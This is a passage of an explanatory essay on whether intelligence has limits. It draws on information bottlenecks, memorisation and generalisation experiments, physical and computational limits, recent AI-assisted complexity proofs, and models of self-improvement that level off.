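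| Operations per second | 10 billion | 10¹⁸ |
| Bits communicated per second | 1 billion | 100 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

If every operation produced one bit worth passing on, the computer could report a second of its own work in 10 seconds, while a person would need about 320 million years to report a second of theirs.

Lawrence argues that this bottleneck explains much of human thought. People can't share their whole state of mind, so each has to build a model of the world and of other people. A small signal can then mean a great deal. In one of his examples, a woman whose mother was seriously ill sits silently on the sofa. Her partner comes home and, without speaking, goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises her partner knows what has happened.

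People also need a model of themselves to predict how they would respond to events. This model is only part of the person, so it has to leave things out. Lawrence's theory therefore proposes an origin for both abstraction and self-knowledge, which is one of the elements of sapience. Genewein and colleagues summarise a later version, in which the bottleneck forces humans to form a hierarchy of abstractions that machines with fast connections may never need.

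An extreme case is Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who wrote a book by blinking one eye after a stroke paralysed him. Lawrence's talk *Mind and Machine Intelligence* estimates that he communicated 6 bits a minute, compared with about 2,000 for a public speaker, and suggests that he could put more thought into each word. But Bauby had formed his concepts long before the stroke, so his case shows that limited communication makes people choose words carefully, not that it creates the ability to think.

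A high ratio of computation to communication can't be enough to produce abstraction, since connecting a supercomputer to the world by telegraph would give it a human-like ratio. Other animals are also a difficulty. If a chimpanzee's brain computes a third as much as ours, but its calls and gestures carry a tenth as much information as speech, its ratio is more than three times ours. Language also probably made abstract thought easier for humans, even though it lowered our ratio.

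Machines might also benefit from the human bottleneck without having one of their own. Human writing already contains the abstractions that people formed to communicate. Genewein and colleagues observe that models trained on it seem able to reason with these abstractions, at least to some degree, though they may remain confined to human concepts.

### Memorising cases or finding the rule

The mechanism is clearer for a shortage of memory. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Suppose a learner sees the answers to 72 of the 144 possible sums. Each answer is one of 12 numbers, so storing it takes about 3.6 bits, and storing all 72 takes about 258 bits. Suppose also that storing the general rule, "add, then subtract 12 if the total is over 12", takes 60 bits. The table shows how three learners would do if they stored as many answers as they could and guessed the rest.

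| Memory | Right on the 72 sums seen | Right on the 72 new sums | Room for the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 72 | 6 | Yes |
| 100 bits | 31 | 6 | Yes |
| 40 bits | 16 | 6 | No |

A learner that used the rule would get all 144 right. The learner with 1,000 bits would gain nothing from it on the sums it has seen, so practicing them gives it no reason to look for the rule. The learner with 100 bits would more than double its score. The learner with 40 bits has the most to gain but no room for the rule. A shortage of memory therefore helps only within a certain range, and even there it gives the learner a reason to find the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will.

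A preference for short descriptions can also lead a learner to use a rule instead of a list of answers, even without any limit on memory. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. The learner tries to minimise the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. For the clock sums, a list of answers is shorter than the rule for up to 16 examples, and the rule is shorter from the 17th onwards.

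This preference can also favour a bad rule when examples are scarce. Suppose "look for grass" is a 10-bit rule for recognising cows in photographs, and correcting its errors takes 0.5 bits per photograph. A better rule takes 100 bits, but correcting its errors takes only 0.1 bits per photograph. With 100 photographs, the crude rule takes 60 bits in total and the better one 110. With 1,000, the totals are 510 and 200. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. A shortage of examples can therefore have the opposite effect to a shortage of memory, although Wang's definition groups insufficient knowledge with insufficient resources.

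### Larger networks that generalise better

As a model approaches the size at which it can fit its training data perfectly, its error on new cases falls and then rises. Beyond that size, the error of many networks falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent. According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), classical statistics advises keeping a model below that size. Yet the larger networks often do better than models built on this advice, which is evidence against the idea that learners need a shortage of memory to find rules. If they did, networks with far more parameters than training examples should memorise the examples and fail on new ones, which is similar to what classical statistics predicts.

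Extra parameters can help a model predict new data. Suppose ten measurements lie close to a straight line. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all of them in only one way, and it may swing far from the line between them. With 1,000 adjustable numbers, infinitely many curves fit the same measurements, and some of these stay close to the line. If the training method tends to pick one of those, the larger model will predict new measurements better.

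A defender of scarcity can reply that training still favours simple solutions even when the network has room for complicated ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that the larger models in the second descent fit their training data about as well as smaller ones, yet can be more compressible. The larger network may therefore have learned the simpler function. On this view, good learning still requires pressure towards simplicity, but that pressure need not come from a lack of space.

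Double descent is not universal. It is strongest when some training labels are wrong, which makes a perfect fit misleading. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that parameter count may be a poor measure of a model's complexity, and that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale. But those studies don't support the simple version of the scarcity argument, because loss usually keeps falling as models grow.

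### Experiments that vary the room to memorise

Despite their size, language models have too little memory to store all the text they are trained on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, but one model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, more than 1,900 times as much.

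When Morris and colleagues used real text instead, models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, they memorised less and learned more of the general patterns in it. Double descent also began when the data exceeded the models' capacity. This is good evidence that a shortage of memory encourages generalisation, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because adding text both fills the memory and provides more evidence of the general patterns.

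Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, separated the two by keeping the data fixed and changing the size of the network. Their task resembled the clock sums, but with division instead of addition and a prime number of hours. With 113 hours there were 6,328 training examples, and a network needed roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise them all. Song and Ye trained ten networks of each size and found several patterns as size increased:

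1. The smallest networks learned neither the examples nor the rule.
2. Slightly larger ones learned the rule without memorising the examples first. In several versions of the task, the smallest successful networks had slightly too few parameters to memorise everything.
3. Networks with enough room to memorise all the examples also learned the rule immediately.
4. Much larger networks showed grokking, memorising the examples first and learning the rule later.

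The second result fits the scarcity argument, but the third shows that scarcity isn't necessary. Song and Ye explain the pattern by whether a network memorises the data or finds the rule first. In a separate test with random answers, they fitted a formula under which memorising takes about 3,100 passes through the data when the data would fill half of a network's capacity, and 37 when it would fill a tenth. The time needed to find the rule fell less steeply with size, so large networks memorised first. With the largest datasets, no size of network consistently memorised first.

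Spare capacity therefore delayed some networks in learning the rule but did not prevent them from learning it. The delay could matter in practice, because someone who stopped training a large network as soon as it had memorised its examples might conclude that it could only memorise. These were small networks learning a task with an exact rule. Spare capacity may have different effects in tasks such as moral judgement, where there may be no short rule to find.

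### Needing some scarcity or having a maximum size

Even if intelligence needs some scarcity, an intelligent system need not have a maximum useful size, because scarcity depends on the system's size relative to its tasks and data. If a developer gives a model ten times the parameters and ten times the data, its memory is as scarce as before. A machine that could store the best move for every position in tic-tac-toe would still lack the memory to do the same for chess. By Wang's definition, an intelligent system must also be open to any task, so a finite one will always meet tasks for which its resources are insufficient.

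Wang doubts that superintelligence makes sense, but for another reason. He argues that if intelligence is a set of principles, a machine that follows them may solve more problems than people can, but people can still comprehend it because they understand the principles. However, people can know the rules of chess and still be unable to predict a strong program's moves. Wang also accepts that one system can be more intelligent than another, for example by adapting more efficiently, and his definition sets no upper limit on intelligence.

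In *Sapients in a Sandbox* (2007), the computer scientist Pablo Noriega described certain features of individual intelligence as intrinsic to sapient behaviour and "inherently bounded". He offers no proof or measurement of the bound, and uses the claim mainly as a reason to start with "simple-minded" agents that have known defects. He proposes combining many of them under strictly enforced rules. He calls the combined systems "asymptotically clever" because designers could keep adding agents with different abilities. A group of agents could therefore keep improving even if he is right that those features are bounded in each individual.

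Judgement may be the part of sapience that depends most on scarcity, because a mind that could examine every plan would never have to decide which ones to examine. A larger mind would still need judgement, because the number of possible plans grows with their length as quickly as the number of travelling salesman routes grows with the number of cities. A much faster mind could examine every plan a few steps further ahead, but it would still have to choose which longer plans to consider.

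## Physical, mathematical and practical ceilings

Physics limits how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy, matter and time, which partly determines how much faster a mind could become. Mathematics also limits what any amount of computing can achieve. Nearly all of these limits are far above present brains and machines. AI might reach other ceilings much sooner, because a particular kind of chip, algorithm or training data can improve a system only so far. Nobody knows how high those ceilings are.

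### Energy and speed

Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit after the physicist Rolf Landauer:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum. The limit follows from thermodynamics, and *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment that came close to it. The researchers erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic particle held by laser light.

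*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ a second. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would be between 70,000 and 7 million times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows. The best AI chips, using very low-precision arithmetic, are up to about 100 times less efficient than the higher estimate for the brain. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), cites a trend in which computations per joule have doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. At that pace, chips would take up to 36 years to reach the limit. The real gap is smaller if each operation erases many bits.

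*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), by contrast, calculates that the brain's computing uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy. It puts the brain's speed at up to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and assumes that each operation erases 128 bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each carries about one signal a second, the brain would have to perform some 60,000 operations per signal, which is hard to believe. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that such comparisons mean little unless researchers state what they count as part of the system and which uses of energy they include.

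A machine can also avoid the Landauer limit by not erasing anything. An adder that outputs only 7 loses information, because its inputs could have been 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. If it also outputs the first input, the second can be recovered, so the adder could run backwards. According to *Information Physics of Intelligence*, such reversible computing can use arbitrarily little energy, but it needs more time and memory.

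Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on computing speed, which the physicist Seth Lloyd worked out in 2000. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) gives the limit as 2Et/πħ operations in time t for a system with energy E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its limit is 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³¹ times the highest of these estimates for a brain. A 1,000-watt chip that performed 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule would fall short of that limit by a factor of 10³⁴. But a one-kilogram machine could reach the limit only by using its entire mass as energy, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, so no ordinary solid computer could come close.

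These limits apply to operations, and more operations don't guarantee more intelligence. Walsh, adapting a remark by the writer Vernor Vinge, points out that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Inefficient hardware can still be intelligent. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* argues that general AI will require new kinds of machine because digital hardware is much less efficient than biology. But a machine a thousand times less efficient than a brain could perform as many operations by using a thousand times the power, or 20 kilowatts.

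### Distance

Hutter distinguishes two ways computing power could grow. In an "inward explosion", the same matter becomes a better and better computer, until it is the best that physics allows. In an "outward explosion", more and more matter becomes computers, until no more is within reach. The speed of light limits both outward growth and how quickly the parts of a large machine can work together.

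The parts of an Earth-sized mind could think quickly on their own, but the speed of light would slow any decision that involved all of them. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, and in that time a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second completes about 127 million cycles. If each cycle lasted a second, a message would take four years to cross the mind. Real cables make the delay longer, roughly 100 milliseconds, because light travels about a third slower in glass and has to go around the planet.

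However, 42 milliseconds is not very long compared with delays in a human brain, where signals along thin fibres between the two halves can take more than 15 milliseconds. An Earth-sized machine could therefore coordinate its parts almost as quickly as a person can, while performing far more operations between messages. The delay becomes much more serious over larger distances. Light takes about 8 minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a galaxy-sized mind would behave more like a scattered civilisation than a single thinker.

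Expansion into space would also be slow. Ord notes that the galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but that growth beyond the solar system is at best cubic, because the volume within reach grows as the cube of the distance travelled. At a constant speed, this volume would be growing by about 33 per cent a year ten years after departure, but by only 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years.

### Undecidable problems

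Some problems have no general solution, however much computing power is available. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker always predicted correctly. We could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stopping if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist. Legg's proof that every predictor fails on some sequence uses the same trick.

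The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it can still be possible to prove whether a particular program stops. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will never stop, though mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove this. A more intelligent mind could settle more such cases, and sooner. Since the halting problem also applies to anything a human can calculate, it gives no reason to think that machine intelligence will level off near the human level.

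A related result, Rice's theorem, establishes that no program can answer any significant question about what every other program computes. An AI system that redesigns itself therefore can't have a general method for proving that each new version will behave as intended, but it could restrict itself to designs it can check. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that people have usually understood well-designed programs despite the theorem, but that with neural networks, researchers can for the most part study only the inputs and outputs.

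### Problems that take too long

Other problems have a general solution that takes too long to use. A machine that checks a billion routes per second would need almost 10 million years to check every route for a travelling salesman with 25 cities. Better methods exist, and Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) puts the best of them at roughly 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. With such a method, the same machine could solve 25 cities in well under a minute, but 100 cities would still take about 40 trillion years because each additional city doubles the work.

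It is hard to prove that no faster method exists, and researchers have been wrong about this. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each mention three of them. They conjectured that, in the worst case, every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with methods whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

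About a month later, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published *An elementary refutation of ETH*, which is only 18 pages long. They had the main ideas themselves but used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. Many researchers had relied on ETH as a limit for 27 years.

The new methods have no practical use yet. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method beats simple trial and error only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Fortnow adds that the new methods give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

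Other limits on computation are now theorems. On the same day in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have more terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant. With 100 rows and columns, the determinant takes about 330,000 multiplications, while the best known method for the permanent takes around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, steps.

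The proofs show that methods using only addition and multiplication have no comparable shortcut for the permanent. However, the proven minimum number of steps grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, so a far better method than the present one might still exist. The more famous conjecture P ≠ NP, that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly, remains unproved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the VP ≠ VNP proofs raised it to 96.

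For a few problems, methods have already reached their ceiling. One is finding the cheapest set of cables that connects every town in a network. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna and two co-authors published a method whose running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. No method can do fundamentally better, because any method has to read the whole network. A greater intelligence could improve only the details, just as it could not improve on perfect play in tic-tac-toe.

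All these results concern the worst case, which may be rare in practice. Fortnow notes that existing tools can solve, or closely approximate, many practical versions of the travelling salesman problem. A delivery company would hardly notice if its routes were 1 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Walsh accepts that AI often succeeds with such shortcuts, but replies that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some kinds of problem, even approximately. Such problems exist, but a mind could fail at all of them and still far surpass humans at the rest.

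### Chaos and other minds

In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict it. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of a thousandth of a degree, and the error doubles every day. After 10 days, it exceeds one degree. Instruments a million times as precise would extend the forecast by only 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster with the original instruments would face the same limit, because the data lack the necessary detail.

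However, people can often succeed without a precise forecast. A pilot who can't predict every gust can still correct the plane's course after each one, and a farmer can put up a greenhouse instead of predicting next month's frost. Averages can also be predictable when single events are not. A more intelligent agent could therefore achieve its goals much better than we do in a chaotic world, even if its forecasts failed almost as soon as ours.

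Ord mentions that other agents can be equally hard to predict. Against an opponent who plays rock-paper-scissors at random, every strategy wins a third of the rounds on average, loses a third and draws a third. A perfect player could also lose an unfair game, such as chess without a queen. These ceilings limit results in particular situations, and a human in the same situation faces them too.

### Ord's list of ceilings

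Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that might stop an AI system from improving. The table adds how well established each one is.

| Ceiling | What sets it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner needs experiments, can lose unfair games and can't predict everything | Proved for particular problems, but not as an overall level |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | Limited energy and matter, with only one star nearby | The physical limits are well tested; how much intelligence they allow is conjecture |
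| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | Researchers can measure present chips but only estimate the best possible one |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Conjectured |
| Training data | Some subjects have few records, especially skills that people can't put into words | Researchers can measure some shortages, but their effect on ability is uncertain |
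| The starting system | An early AI may have flaws that stop it from improving further | Conjectured |

An AI system can improve only until it reaches its lowest ceiling. Suppose humans score 1, and the ceilings are a million for intelligence itself, 1,000 for silicon chips, 50 for neural networks and 3 for the available data. The system would stop at 3. If better data removed that ceiling, it would continue to 50. Ord points out that people discussing self-improving AI sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and so imagine that the result would be perfectly rational or all-knowing. If AI systems stopped at lower ceilings, two that started from different designs might end at different levels.

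The lower ceilings support the bounded view only for particular kinds of system. Engineers can get past a limit on silicon chips by using another material, or a limit on neural networks by finding another algorithm. But this could take decades, and a ceiling that lasts that long matters a great deal for planning, even if it doesn't limit minds permanently.

### How self-improvement levels off

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better successor, which could do the same, leading to an intelligence explosion. Walsh objected in 2016 that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. Neural networks had learned to recognise speech, for example, but people had made all the improvements to the learning algorithms. AI systems have since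 begun to contribute to AI development. Ord describes systems that have found a faster way to multiply matrices, helped write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, though he calls these minor examples of partial automation.

If ability *A* grows in proportion to its present level, its growth rate is *kA*, where *k* is a constant, and the result is exponential growth. Ord adds a braking term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels the growth:

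growth rate of A = kA − kA²/K

*K* is the ceiling. The table shows the growth rate when *k* is 1 per year and *K* is 100.

| Ability | Growth per year without a ceiling | Growth per year with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Early progress is very weak evidence of where the ceiling is. Starting from 1, the system takes 2.40 years to reach 10 if the ceiling is 100, and 2.31 years if it is 1,000. No existing measure of intelligence is precise enough to detect this difference, so rapid progress today is compatible with a ceiling just above current systems or far beyond them. The same kind of braking term can stop growth that is faster than exponential. Ord suggests that the brake could be a system's own growing size and complexity, in which case the system might stop improving well before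 it reached the best possible design.

Diminishing returns don't always produce a ceiling. They do in Walsh's example, where each improvement is half as large as the last, so a system that starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on will never reach 2. But if the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total has no limit, even though they also shrink towards zero. This system would pass 2 after three improvements but need more than 12,000 to reach 10, so in practice it would hardly seem different from one with a ceiling.

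The time each improvement takes matters as much as its size. Ord describes a simple model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, in which AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. These systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years, by which point the speed would be infinite.

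If each cycle must take at least three months, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips, the first five doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 years. After four years, the computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then grows 16-fold a year. Ord proves that a minimum cycle time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of cycles fit into that time.

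He thinks such a minimum is very likely. A new technology for making chips can take decades to develop and a better method of training takes months. An AI system can revise the software around a model in seconds, but that alone would probably soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same. Ord therefore considers the following sequence plausible:

1. Humans do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
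2. AI systems take over more of the research. Each cycle gets shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A minimum cycle time doesn't make progress slow or safe. If AI made research only ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord also notes that many recent models of self-improvement track the efficiency of AI systems rather than their intelligence. If intelligence reached a ceiling, falling costs could still make huge numbers of systems at that level affordable. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs fall fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

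### Whether the limit is near the human level

Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have a limit not far above the human level. He grants that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than those on brains, but argues that complex systems can have other limits, such as Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence is also complex, so it might have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to believe that humans are close to this limit, but little reason to believe that it is far beyond us.

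Dunbar's number is weak evidence for a general ceiling on intelligence. It comes from a correlation between brain size and group size among primates, so the limit rises as brains grow. At most, it suggests that a brain of a given size and design has a ceiling.

Another of Walsh's arguments makes a limit near the human level less likely. He criticises the idea that AI will take off once it reaches human intelligence, because humans are only one point on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice. He says Copernicus and Darwin should have taught us that we are not special. If we are not, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the ceiling on all possible minds to lie just above us. A defender of a near-human limit could reply that evolution might have pushed human intelligence up until it reached the ceiling. But the constraints of energy, wiring and childbirth would explain why evolution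 stopped where it did, even if the ceiling is much higher.

In reply to arguments from physics, Hutter says that today's computers are extremely far from the limits. He expects the laws of nature to prevent infinite growth, but thinks that turning the Earth into the best possible computer would transform the world almost as much as infinite growth would. This answers Walsh only if more computing keeps producing more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues are less confident. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, say that nobody knows when it will begin to slow, and allow that present methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. They also stress that even a mind far above human level might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

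The AI proofs of 2026 are more direct evidence that humans are below any ceiling in mathematics. VP ≠ VNP had been open since the 1970s, and Aaronson writes that his wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on the cable problem that AI helped to solve. These results are consistent with Walsh's forecast that AI would surpass humans within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that its intelligence would grow exponentially. There is no comparable evidence about judging what to do, because no proof checker can confirm that a machine's judgement was better than the wisest human's.
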